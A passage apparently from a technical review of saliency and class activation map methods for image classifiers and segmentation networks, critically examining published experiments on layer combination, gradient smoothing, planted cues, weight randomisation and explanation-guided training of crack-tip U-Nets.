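| Stages | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.31 | 26.23 | 26.14 |
| 3 to 5 | 22.84 | not reported | not reported |
| 1 to 5 | 21.57 | 26.87 | 30.83 |

Adding four shallow stages lowered the score of ordinary Grad-CAM by 3.74 points, but raised it by 0.64 when Grad-CAM used only the positive gradients and raised LayerCAM's score by 4.69. Dong and colleagues conclude that simply adding layers may do harm. Dropping the weakest fifth of the positive gradients, in addition to the negative ones, raised the five-stage Grad-CAM score from 26.87 to 28.34, still below LayerCAM's.

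Adding the shallow stages also changed the masks differently in the two methods. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the mask covers. In LayerCAM, going from one stage to five raised precision from 43.41% to 52.07% and recall only from 43.0% to 45.3%, so the masks mostly lost background. In Grad-CAM with positive gradients, recall rose from 44.1% to 48.56% while precision fell from 42.46% to 40.86%, so the masks covered more of the object but also included relatively more background. The classifier was the same in both cases, so these differences come from the method, and the two results can't both show what the classifier used.

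On KSDD2, a collection of photographs of surface defects, the methods' ranking reversed. LayerCAM rose from 20.50 with one stage to 28.92 with five, but five-stage Grad-CAM with only positive gradients reached 33.01, or 35.37 without the weakest fifth of those gradients. Ordinary Grad-CAM at the last stage scored 25.73. The rise from 25.73 to 33.01 reflects both adding layers and dropping negative gradients, and the published scores don't separate the two effects. Dong and colleagues also varied the share of positive gradients they dropped from 0 to 90%. For Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and FullGrad, the score first rose and then fell, with improvements mostly between 0 and 40%.

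Grad-CAM++ scored 20.32 on PASCAL VOC, almost six points below Grad-CAM with positive gradients at the last stage, even though the two methods are practically the same according to Lerma and Lucas. The outliers they found might explain some of the gap, but it could also come from implementation details, which would then matter about as much as the choice of layers.

Differences between studies can be larger still. *Region-CAM* (2025), which proposes another way of making masks from a classifier, reports a score of 46.51% for the original CAM on the PASCAL VOC training images. This is 21 points above the Grad-CAM score of Dong and colleagues, although the two methods are closely related and are equivalent for some classifiers. Most of the gap presumably comes from differences in the classifier and in how each study turns heatmaps into masks. A score for combined layers from one study therefore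 can't be compared with a score for a single layer from another.

All these numbers measure how well a classifier's map fits the labelled object. If a classifier recognises a bird by its head, and the head fills a fifth of the bird, a map of exactly the head has an IoU of 0.2. If adding shallow layers then spread the map over the whole bird, the IoU would rise to 1 but the explanation would get worse. The gain in precision could also be misleading, because the classifier may have relied on some of the background that was removed from the map.

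The same limit applies to most of the evidence for LayerCAM. Jiang and colleagues evaluated it on weakly supervised localisation and segmentation, which both compare maps with labelled objects. *Region-CAM* reports a localisation accuracy of 51.7% on ImageNet, 4.5% better than LayerCAM, which is a reason to prefer Region-CAM for drawing boxes around objects. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) shows a sharp shallow-layer map of a butterfly next to maps from three older methods, but this only compares how the maps look.

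These experiments show that a result about layers holds only for a particular weighting rule. They don't show what would happen in a U-Net, where the shallow layers feed the output directly through skip connections.

### Smoothed gradients on brain lesions

Spagnolo and colleagues used the same smoothing for all their SmoothGrad maps of multiple sclerosis lesions and did not compare them with maps made with plain gradients or other amounts of noise. Their findings therefore describe the smoothed maps without showing how the smoothing affected them.

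Lesions are brighter than the surrounding tissue in one of the network's two input scans (FLAIR) and darker in the other (MPRAGE). The gradients were mostly positive inside a lesion and negative around it in FLAIR, and the reverse in MPRAGE. This makes sense, since more contrast between lesion and surroundings should raise the lesion score. Leaving out values close to zero, the median positive gradient was 0.50 in FLAIR and the median negative gradient was −0.20 in MPRAGE. The researchers conclude that FLAIR contributes more, which fits with most such lesions being easier to see in it.

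They also compared the highest and lowest gradients for lesions that the network found, lesions that it missed, false detections and lesion-free spheres placed at random. The values are for FLAIR:

| Region | Number | Median highest gradient | Median lowest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 3,050 | 1.997 | −0.639 |
| False detection | 1,818 | 1.630 | −0.522 |
| Missed lesion | 789 | 1.202 | −0.359 |
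| Lesion-free sphere | 1,010 | 0.465 | −0.245 |

All the differences were highly significant, and Spagnolo and colleagues suggest using the gradients to flag errors. But with thousands of regions, even groups that overlap heavily will differ significantly, so the p-values don't show how many errors a user would catch. The network's own lesion scores would also put the groups in roughly the same order as the table, since by definition false detections scored above its threshold and missed lesions below it. The gradients would be useful only if they separated true from false detections better than those scores do. The researchers also acknowledge that someone has to point to a missed lesion before it can be checked.

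Lesion size may also explain some of the difference between 1.997 and 1.630, if correct detections are larger on average than false ones. Taking the largest gradient over a lesion avoids the bias against large lesions that averaging introduces, but it may favour them instead, because the largest of a hundred values tends to exceed the largest of ten.

In the study's most informative tests, the researchers copied a clearly visible lesion to other places in the images of ten patients. The network detected copies placed in healthy white matter, and the smoothed maps resembled those of real lesions. It missed copies placed outside the skull, even when the researchers included 3 mm of surrounding tissue. Including that tissue raised the peaks in the map, so a brighter map did not mean that the network had detected the lesion.

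They then blanked out everything except the lesion in 178 cases and restored the surrounding tissue one layer at a time. The network detected none of the isolated lesions, but it had detected all 178 by the time 7 mm of tissue was restored, counting a lesion as detected if at least one voxel passed the threshold. The average score kept rising until the restored tissue extended 12 to 15 mm from the lesion's edge. An isolated lesion on a blank background is unlike anything in training, so the 7 mm may partly measure how much tissue it takes for the scan to look normal, but the network clearly needed more than the lesion itself.

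This result is hard to infer from the smoothed maps. Blanking out the lesion's surroundings made the network miss the lesion altogether, although the negative gradients there in the FLAIR map suggest that darkening them would raise the lesion score. The MPRAGE gradients have the opposite signs, which may explain part of this, but the main reason is probably that gradients describe the effects of small changes, and averaging over such weak noise extends this to only slightly larger ones. The map's extent is also misleading, because its values did not reach zero until about 44 mm from the lesion, roughly three times as far as the tissue that made a measurable difference.

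### When smoothing removes a signal

Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad with ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the classifier, and found that the ordinary version did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did clearly better than random. Both methods use the same noisy copies of the image and differ only in how they combine the gradients.

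The algebra suggests a reason. If a pixel's gradients over four noisy copies are 3, −3, 3 and −3, their average is zero, but the average of their squares is 9. In general, for noisy gradients $g_1, \dots, g_N$ with mean $\bar{g}$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^2 = \bar{g}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

SmoothGrad-Squared therefore gives a high rank to pixels whose gradients vary a lot, while ordinary smoothing averages this variation away. At least for these classifiers, some of what looked like noise seems to have indicated that the pixel mattered. Squaring also discards the gradient's sign, so the map no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

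This test relied on newly trained networks. It also ranked individual input pixels, whereas smoothing a class activation map averages gradients at a deeper layer. The result is a good reason not to assume that smoothing helps, but it doesn't show whether smoothing would help a class activation map of a U-Net.

### Filtering the finished map

Dekdegue and colleagues tested the filter in Fusion-CAM, which sets the lowest 10% of a Grad-CAM map to zero before merging it with a Score-CAM map. They multiplied each image by the finished map, so that only the highlighted parts remained visible, and ran the classifier again. With $y_i$ for the original class score of image $i$ and $o_i$ for the score after masking, the average drop over $N$ images is

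$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, y_i - o_i)}{y_i}$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as a drop of 25%. A second measure, the average increase, is the percentage of images whose score rises. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found:

| Version | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two maps | 17.96 | 36.75 |
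| Sum with the 10% filter | 17.10 | 36.95 |
| Weighted sum | 15.26 | 38.55 |
| Full method without the filter | 13.73 | 41.00 |
| Full method | 13.25 | 42.25 |

The filter lowered the average drop by 0.86 points in the plain sum and by 0.48 in the full method. It changed the average increase by 0.2 points in the plain sum. The size of the steps in the results suggests a test set of 2,000 images, in which case 0.2 points would be four images. The small effect isn't surprising, because Grad-CAM ends in a ReLU, and if that has already set 10% of the map to zero, the filter changes nothing.

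Stronger filters gave worse results on ImageNet. Removing 20% gave an average drop of 13.87, slightly worse than no filter, and removing 50% gave 15.72. The 10% optimum is therefore narrow on ImageNet, and Dekdegue and colleagues report the gain on the same images they used to compare the thresholds. On PlantVillage, a collection of photographs of plant diseases, the average drop stayed between 6.17 and 6.25 regardless of the percentage removed.

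The weights helped more than the filter, but they had an advantage because Fusion-CAM sets them from the class scores of masked images, which is nearly what the average drop measures. The filter may even have been at a disadvantage, since hiding more of an image usually lowers the score. The filter's improvement is therefore modest evidence that the weakest tenth of these maps was unnecessary for this classifier and this kind of masking. Dekdegue and colleagues used deletion and insertion tests to compare Fusion-CAM with other methods, but their ablation of the filter uses only the drop and the increase.

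### A comparison that would settle the matter

To find out whether combined layers explain a segmentation network better, researchers would change only the set of layers and keep the trained network, target region, weighting rule and normalisation the same. This would take little computing time. One backward pass yields the gradients at every layer. The four encoder blocks and the bottleneck of a U-Net allow 31 different sets, and testing each at ten levels of deletion takes 310 forward passes per image, about a third of what a single Score-CAM map needs at the original U-Net's bottleneck.

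The weighting rule should apply each gradient at its own position and keep the negative ones. Averaged gradients would mix the effect of the layer with an error that may itself change with depth. Four sets are particularly worth comparing:

| Set of layers | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | The usual single layer, which misses the skip connections |
| First encoder block | A single layer that all the evidence passes through |
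| Skip copies and bottleneck | Covers every path exactly once |
| All encoder blocks and bottleneck | The usual combination, which counts some evidence several times |

The researchers should compare the combination with the first encoder block alone, as well as with the bottleneck. If the combination beats the bottleneck, the reason might be that it includes the first encoder block, which could do just as well alone. The result may also depend on whether each layer's map is scaled before adding, so the researchers should run the whole comparison twice, once with scaling for every set of layers and once without.

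Comparing a combined map with a bottleneck map requires a separate control for resolution. The combined map can pick out a thin strip of pixels, while the bottleneck map can only pick out broad patches, and this difference alone may affect a deletion test. Averaging the combined map over blocks the size of a bottleneck cell and testing it again would separate the effect of resolution from that of the evidence in the skip connections. If the averaged map no longer outperforms the bottleneck map, the combined map's advantage came from its finer grid.

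The researchers could use the context test that deletes only pixels outside the target, and repeat it with several ways of filling the deleted pixels. They could also run a second test inside the target to check whether the finer maps rank the object's parts better. The two results might well differ, since shallow layers could add detail about the object but not about its context.

The sets of layers also have to be compared within each network. In the crack-tip study, ten conventionally trained U-Nets had an average deletion AUC of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.22, although the method and the layers were the same. If each set of layers were scored on separate networks, detecting a 0.05 improvement in AUC from combining layers with the usual 80% probability would take about 300 networks per set. If each network supplies both scores and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.05,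 about ten networks are enough.

The same design would work for smoothing, with the layers fixed and only the number of noisy copies and the strength of the noise changing. It should measure stability and faithfulness separately, because averaging 50 copies makes a map more stable almost automatically, and only the deletion test can show whether the smoother map is also a better explanation. A plain-gradient map with an ordinary blur would be a useful control because it needs one backward pass instead of 50. Researchers should choose any threshold or noise level on one set of images and report the result on another.

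## Controlled experiments on what the network relies on

Deletion tests and layer comparisons can't check a map against a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance what the network relied on. In a controlled experiment, researchers determine part of the answer themselves. They can plant a cue in the training images and check whether the maps highlight it. They can replace the trained weights with random numbers, which should change the maps. They can also train a network to produce a particular map and see what happens to its predictions.

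### Digits on predictive backgrounds

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, planted a cue in images for a segmentation network. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one handwritten digit filled with a texture. The background has one texture in its upper half and another in its lower half. The network has to label the digit's pixels with the right digit and all other pixels as background.

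In the unbiased dataset, all 25 textures appear equally often with every digit. In the biased versions, one digit always appears with a particular texture, which fills either the upper or the lower half of the background. That texture never appears with any other digit under a strong bias, but appears with the others at the usual rate under a weak bias. The researchers combined ten digits with five textures and generated each training set with five random seeds.

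They then checked that the networks had learned the cue, since a network can ignore a planted cue. On unbiased test images, the IoU for the biased digit clearly fell, and it fell further under the strong bias. The networks also segmented other digits less accurately. For example, a bias on nines made the network worse at segmenting fours, which look similar.

The researchers' own method, grid saliency, searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that the network needs. It starts with the digit on a plain background and restores the surroundings through a mask $m$, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible). Write $x_m$ for the resulting image and $p_j^c$ for the probability of class $c$ at pixel $j$ of the target region $M$. The method looks for the mask that minimises

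$$\lambda \sum_i m_i + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{j \in M} \max\bigl(0,\; p_j^c(x) - p_j^c(x_m)\bigr)$$

The first term penalises visible surroundings, and the second penalises any probability lost inside the target region. If the network recognises the digit without its surroundings, the best mask is empty. The mask has only 4 by 4 cells, because a finer one could exploit quirks of the network.

Hoyer and colleagues compared grid saliency with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all computed at the input image. They didn't test any class activation map. For each method, they looked only at the part of the map outside the digit, and they averaged the gradient maps over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels to match the resolution of the grid saliency maps.

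They used two measures. With $L_i$ for the map's value at pixel $i$, $C$ for all pixels outside the digit and $C_{\text{bias}}$ for those in the half with the planted texture, the measures are

$$\mathrm{Detection} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} L_i, \qquad \mathrm{Localisation} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C_{\text{bias}}} L_i}{\sum_{i \in C} L_i}$$

Suppose a map has the value 0.6 throughout the half with the planted texture and 0.2 throughout the other half, and the digit covers equal parts of both. The detection score is then 0.4 and the localisation score is 0.75. A uniform map would have a localisation score of 0.5 at any brightness. A method detects the bias if its detection score is higher for the biased digit than for the others.

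| Method | Detection of the bias | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Unreliable | About 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Unreliable | About 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | High, but also high for unbiased digits | About 0.5 |
| Grid saliency | Clearly higher for the biased digit | Above 0.9 |

Results for plain gradients and SmoothGrad depended heavily on which texture the researchers had planted, and for some textures the maps were brighter in the wrong half. The researchers attribute this to gradients being sensitive to fine patterns. Grid saliency gave similar results with three encoders.

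This experiment gives the most direct evidence so far on smoothing in a segmentation network. SmoothGrad averaged the gradients over 25 noisy copies of each image, and the researchers then averaged its maps over blocks. Neither step was enough to locate a cue that filled half the background. If the network recognised the digit from its shape and the texture together, small changes to the texture may have had little effect, and averaging more gradients would not correct that.

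However, the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 may overstate how badly the gradients failed. To segment a digit, a network has to find its outline, so the background pixels just outside the digit matter in both halves. A faithful map could highlight the whole outline and still score near 0.5 for localisation. Grid saliency avoids this because the plain background already makes the outline visible, and the researchers chose its shade to preserve the contrast. Leaving out a narrow margin around the digit would have made the comparison fairer.

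The code for generating the images is public, so other researchers could run the same test on class activation maps. A bottleneck map could be fine enough to separate the two halves, since halving a 64-pixel image four times leaves a 4-by-4 grid. Seg-Grad-CAM might do well despite averaging its gradients, because a channel that detects the planted texture is active where the texture is, and the evidence is in the same place. To expose the averaging error, the images would need a second patch of the same texture, too far from the digit to affect its pixels.

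The test would also provide little information about skip connections. Each feature in the first skip connection depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, so texture far from the digit has to reach the digit's pixels through deeper layers. A cue right beside the digit, such as a thin coloured rim, would better show whether combining layers recovers evidence that a bottleneck map misses.

### From planted cues to street scenes

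Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, where they had planted nothing. For riders that the network labelled correctly, 22% of the saliency outside the target fell on bicycles. When the network mistook part of a rider for a pedestrian, the share on bicycles fell to 10%, while the share on buildings rose from 11% to 24%. For pedestrians, the share on bicycles was 3% when the network labelled them correctly and 18% when it mistook them for riders.

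These figures suggest that the network uses bicycles to tell riders from pedestrians. But pedestrians mistaken for riders may stand closer to bicycles, in which case any map of their surroundings would overlap more with a bicycle. The researchers partly corrected for this in their analysis of whole objects by comparing the maps with a band of fixed total area around the objects, but they don't report that comparison for the errors.

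The researchers kept only maps whose visible surroundings restored about 90% of the original probability, so these maps show context that is sufficient for the prediction, though other context might also have been sufficient. They tested reliance on context directly in only one image, a photograph from another collection in which the network had labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When they removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly.

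### Cues that the user doesn't know about

In the digit experiment, the tester knows where the cue is. A user looking for an unknown fault has a harder task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset they tied one class to a cue, which was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

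To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted a classifier as "spurious" if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class tied to the cue, and as "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10%. This check doesn't depend on any explanation method.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients on the way back through each ReLU. They again tested no class activation maps. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

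| Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious classifier on images with the cue, against an ideal map of the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal classifiers on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal classifiers on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps could therefore reveal a visible tag to someone who already suspected it and chose images containing it, but they hardly revealed the blur. False alarms were also common. Maps from the normal classifier resembled the ideal map of the tag with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, even though that classifier didn't use the tag. A small bright object on an X-ray may produce large gradients whether or not it affects the class.

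The comparison on images without the cue is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can't reliably expose an unknown cue. But when the cue was the tag, the similarity for three of the four methods was between 0.35 and 0.39. That is weak by their own scale, so the two classifiers' maps did differ. Two normal classifiers trained separately might differ just as much, but Adebayo and colleagues don't report that baseline. A user would also rarely have a normal classifier to compare against.

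The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible cues and others didn't. These are the median answers for SmoothGrad and for a control group that saw only predictions:

| Classifier and participants | SmoothGrad | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, not told of cues | 4 | 4 |
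| Spurious, not told of cues | 3 | 4 |
| Normal, told of cues | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious, told of cues | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad seems to have made people somewhat more cautious about the spurious classifier. Their median answer was one point lower for it than for the normal classifier, whether or not they knew about possible cues, but it was still neutral. Participants tended to reject the spurious classifier only if they knew about possible cues and used a different kind of explanation, which scores how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user.

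These results weaken one common argument for using class activation maps in segmentation. Taremi and colleagues were reassured because their tumour maps showed no shortcut, but the maps might not have shown a shortcut like the blurred background even if the network had used it. The results don't directly measure how well the maps work for segmentation.

### A highlight where the cue is missing

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes that an AI model largely wrote, includes a small classification experiment with Grad-CAM. The classifier had to tell cats from automobiles in tiny photographs, with 300 training images per class. For one version of the classifier, every automobile image in the training set had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in its top left corner.

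This version reached 98.0% accuracy when the test automobiles had the square and 63.0% when they didn't. An ordinary classifier scored 83.5% and 86.5% respectively, so the first classifier had almost certainly learned the shortcut. If cats and automobiles were equally common and it got nearly every cat right, it recognised only about a quarter of the unmarked automobiles.

Birchfield then counted how often each map's highest value fell inside the corner square:

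| Classifier | Test images | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | With square | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | With square | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Without square | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM clearly succeeded in the first two rows. It highlighted the square for the classifier that used it and not for the one that didn't, so it wasn't simply responding to a bright patch. The third row is more puzzling, because the corner of those images contains only ordinary photograph. Birchfield sees the 92% as a strength, arguing that Grad-CAM detects the shortcut even when the square isn't there.

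This view has some merit. Putting a white square in the corner changes many of the classifier's answers, so a map that always highlights the corner correctly shows where the classifier can be misled. In the study of hidden cues by Adebayo and colleagues, the hardest task was to find a fault using images without the cue, and in this experiment Grad-CAM gave a strong hint from such images.

But an explanation of one image should show what produced the score for that image. In a map for the class "automobile", a bright corner without a square suggests evidence that isn't there. In a map for "cat", highlighting the corner may be reasonable, because the missing square makes the classifier more likely to predict "cat". Even then, Grad-CAM can only display active channels, so it could highlight the corner only if some channel responded to an ordinary corner.

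Part of the puzzle may come from recording only the peak's position. Suppose a channel that detects the white square has an activation of 10 in the corner when the square is present, 1 there when it's absent, and 0 everywhere else. The peak is in the corner both times, and rescaling each map to the range from 0 to 1 makes the two maps identical. Zero padding could cause the weak response by giving the corner a distinctive pattern, if this network's convolutions use it as those in other small networks in the notes do. Comparing the maps before rescaling would show whether the corner response was weaker without the square.

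A further test would swap the corners of unmarked images and run the classifier again. If the scores changed noticeably, the corner would be influencing the classifier's output on those images. If they hardly changed, the highlight would reflect something the classifier had learned but wasn't using there. Until someone runs such a test, the 92% is better evidence of how the classifier behaves in general than of what determined any one output.

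The experiment is also small. All the peak rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit a sample of 25 images. With 23 hits out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 99%. Hits in the corner were also easy to count because the square's location was known. In a segmentation network, the corner might also light up only because its own pixels belonged to the target region, as in the sky example.

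### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Planting a cue requires training a new network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper led by Adebayo, proposed tests that can start from an existing one. The reasoning is that a network's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so if the gradient is used as the explanation, any change in the weights changes it.

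The researchers randomised the weights in three ways: all at once, cumulatively from the output layer back towards the image, or one layer at a time while keeping the others. Each time, they compared the new map with the original. In a companion test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise its training images, so its maps shouldn't highlight the features that distinguish the real classes.

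The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that Grad-CAM's maps change greatly as the weights are randomised, while Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, acts largely as an edge detector. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues likewise report that Grad-CAM passes both the weight test and the label test, and that the guided methods fail.

The results for other methods are less consistent. In the textbook account, plain gradients and SmoothGrad change considerably. But *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that in a medical image classifier, Grad-CAM degraded while plain gradients hardly changed. That study measured overlap with labelled abnormalities as well as the similarity of the maps, which may explain part of the difference. Grad-CAM's result holds in both settings.

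A faithful map must pass the randomisation test, unless the randomised layers contribute little to the output. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues point out that a very large network may have some layers like this, so a faithful map could stay the same when they are randomised. Testers can allow for this by also measuring how much the output changes. If randomising a layer barely changes the logits, a stable map is no cause for concern.

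Passing the test isn't enough to show that a map is right, because the test only measures whether the map changes when the weights are randomised. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of coloured squares would pass. A Grad-CAM map with the averaging error can also pass. In the earlier 2 by 2 example, the map peaked at a position where the gradient was zero. Randomising the weights would change the activations and gradients, and therefore the map, but the original map would still have been wrong.

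In segmentation, a map can also pass the weight randomization test by merely reproducing the network's output, since randomizing the weights changes that output. This is a known problem in late decoder layers.

Combining layers might make a map look worse on the randomisation test. In the textbook account, maps of gradient times input still show the outline of a bird however many layers are randomised, because the gradient is multiplied by the image itself. Shallow feature maps also contain many edges, since even random filters respond to them. A map that combines shallow and deep layers may therefore change less under randomisation than a bottleneck map. If so, some of the fine detail in the combined map may come from the image rather than from what the network learned.

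Published weight randomisation tests for segmentation networks are hard to find. The closest is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which applies the tests to networks that draw boxes around objects. Like segmentation networks, object detectors make many predictions per image, so the tester has to choose what to explain, but they don't label every pixel.

A segmentation version of the randomisation test would have to keep the target region fixed. If the tester recomputed the region from the randomised network's prediction, the map could change simply because the target pixels had changed. Randomising one layer at a time would be especially informative in a U-Net, because the skip connections still carry information from trained encoder layers when only the bottleneck is random. Comparing the change in the map with the change in the logits would help show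 whether the map gives those connections the right weight.

### Training a network to produce a chosen map

*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* made the map itself part of the training. The researchers were worried because an ordinary U-Net's maps mainly highlighted the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain artefacts. They wanted the network to use the stress field around the tip instead, which fracture mechanics describes with well-established formulas. They added a penalty for maps that differ from a chosen pattern:

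$$\text{Loss} = \text{Dice loss} + \lambda \left(1 - \frac{L \cdot T}{\|L\|\,\|T\|}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the network's map, $T$ is the target pattern, and the fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two patterns are proportional. The Dice loss is 1 minus the Dice overlap. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 2. Larger values could damage the network's predictions within a few passes through the training data, and small ones had too little effect on the maps. The network trained for 30 passes on segmentation alone, then 370 with the penalty.

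The map was Grad-CAM++ aggregated over the encoder layers. The researchers tried two physical targets and two misleading ones:

| Target | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Binary physical | 1 where the calculated stress exceeds a threshold, 0 elsewhere |
| Gradual physical | Increases with the calculated stress between two limits |
| Binary misleading | A square in the bottom right corner |
| Gradual misleading | Brightest at the top right and bottom right corners, fading with distance |

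They trained ten networks for each target and, as a reference, ten without a target. The next table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, before and after the guided phase. It also gives the Dice loss on the validation images and the reliability on 102 measurements from an experiment with different geometry and loading.

| Training | Deletion area before | Deletion area after | Dice loss | Reliability on different data |
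|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary physical | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.94 ± 0.05 |
| Gradual physical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 ± 0.28 |
| Binary misleading | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Gradual misleading | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.85 ± 0.08 |
| No guidance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

With physical targets, the deletion area fell by about a third and the Dice loss was significantly lower than without guidance. With misleading targets, the deletion area rose, but the Dice loss was no worse than the reference. The researchers conclude that physical guidance makes the maps more faithful and helps the network generalise.

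### How strong the gains are

The location of the targets partly explains the gain in deletion area. The physical targets cover the pixels that the network has to label, and any map that ranks those pixels first has an advantage in a deletion test. The misleading targets lie in the corners, so disturbing the highest-ranked pixels there leaves the tip intact for longer. A network trained to produce maps near the tip would therefore tend to score better on deletion even if its use of the stress field had not changed.

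The reference networks have the same mean, standard deviation and confidence interval before and after, which could mean that the researchers measured them only once. The researchers argue that longer training can't explain the changes, because the reference stayed at 0.60. That argument fails if 0.60 was measured only at the end. The other 40 networks averaged about 0.49 after the first 30 passes, when they too had trained on segmentation alone. In that case, ordinary training might have raised the area from about 0.49 to 0.60, and the misleading targets would have done no additional harm.

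With ten networks per group, that gap could also be due to chance. The physical networks' advantage over the reference at the end of training is better supported, with a reported p-value of 0.0003, while the misleading networks didn't differ significantly from the reference.

The score of a random ranking would be a useful baseline. Because the researchers calibrated their noise on random pixels, the Dice overlap for such a ranking should fall roughly in a straight line. If that line ran from 1 to 0 over the whole image, a random ranking would score about 0.5, and the unguided maps, at 0.60, would be no better than random on this test. That would weaken the case for Grad-CAM++ with encoder aggregation, which the researchers had chosen partly for its strong evaluation results on another trained network.

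On data that differ from the training data, reliability was measured as the share of predictions that consist of exactly one connected patch. These data have no labels, so the score doesn't show whether the patch is in the right place. The binary physical target raised reliability from 0.86 to 0.94, but the gradual one lowered it to 0.67, the worst result, with large differences between networks. Overall, the physical networks were not significantly more reliable than the reference. On a second unlabelled set, closer to the training data, every group scored 0.97 or 0.98.

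Both physical targets come from the same stress calculation, so their physical meaning alone can't explain why one helped and the other didn't. In this experiment, the networks trained on the gradual target produced the maps with the best deletion area but were the least reliable on unfamiliar data.

The choice of training epoch adds some uncertainty to the Dice losses. The researchers kept each network from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest validation loss. They acknowledge that the results therefore describe peak performance, but argue that comparisons remain fair because they treated every group alike. This holds only if the losses fluctuate equally in every group. If two groups both average 0.75 over many epochs, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.03, their best epochs might reach about 0.72 and 0.66, although neither group is better on average. Testing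 the networks on a separate set of labelled images, used only after choosing the epoch, would remove the problem.

### Maps that move without a loss of accuracy

The networks trained on misleading targets are the most informative for judging whether a map can be trusted. Their maps roughly highlighted the corners, yet the networks still found crack tips as well as the reference networks did. The maps matched the misleading targets clearly less well than the physical ones, so they were somewhat harder to steer toward misleading targets.

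The researchers suggest that all the guided networks, including the misled ones, benefited from avoiding the artefacts along the crack. The areas highlighted in the misled networks' maps also contain some information about the stress field, which may have been enough for the predictions. If so, the maps correctly show that the networks changed what they used. This is possible because a crack affects displacements well away from its tip. But disturbing the highlighted pixels did not disrupt the predictions quickly, so the networks are unlikely to have relied heavily on the corners.

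Alternatively, the training may have changed the maps without much changing how the networks find the tip. This is possible because Grad-CAM++ gives each channel one weight for all positions. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 in the corner and 0 at the crack tip, while its gradient is 0 in the corner and 2 at the tip. The positive gradient gives the whole channel a positive weight, so the map highlights the corner, even though the product of activation and gradient is zero at both positions. A network could satisfy the penalty by creating such a channel, while barely changing how it finds the tip.

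The choice of target region is a second possible reason the corner lights up, because the maps explain the average crack-tip logit over the entire output. A feature that raises a logit in the corner from −10 to −8 raises this average and can light up the corner, even though the network still labels the corner as having no crack tip. Elementwise weighting would remove the first cause, and restricting the target region to the predicted tip would remove the second. The researchers didn't test either change.

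Whichever explanation is right, good accuracy and a sensible map don't establish that the network relies on sensible features. If misleading targets can change a map without harming accuracy, a physically sensible target might also produce the expected map without changing what the network uses. The risk is greatest when the same map serves as both a training target and evidence, because its agreement with the experts' expectations then partly measures how well the training worked. *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (Gipiškis, 2025) showed that altering the input image can also manipulate a segmentation network's explanations.

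A better check on guided training would test the networks without using the maps. The researchers could disturb the crack path, the stress field around the tip and the corners one at a time, using patches of equal size and leaving the tip's pixels untouched. If guidance changed what the networks use, those trained on physical targets should be less sensitive to the crack path and more sensitive to the stress field than unguided networks. If it changed only the maps, the guided and unguided networks would respond in much the same way.
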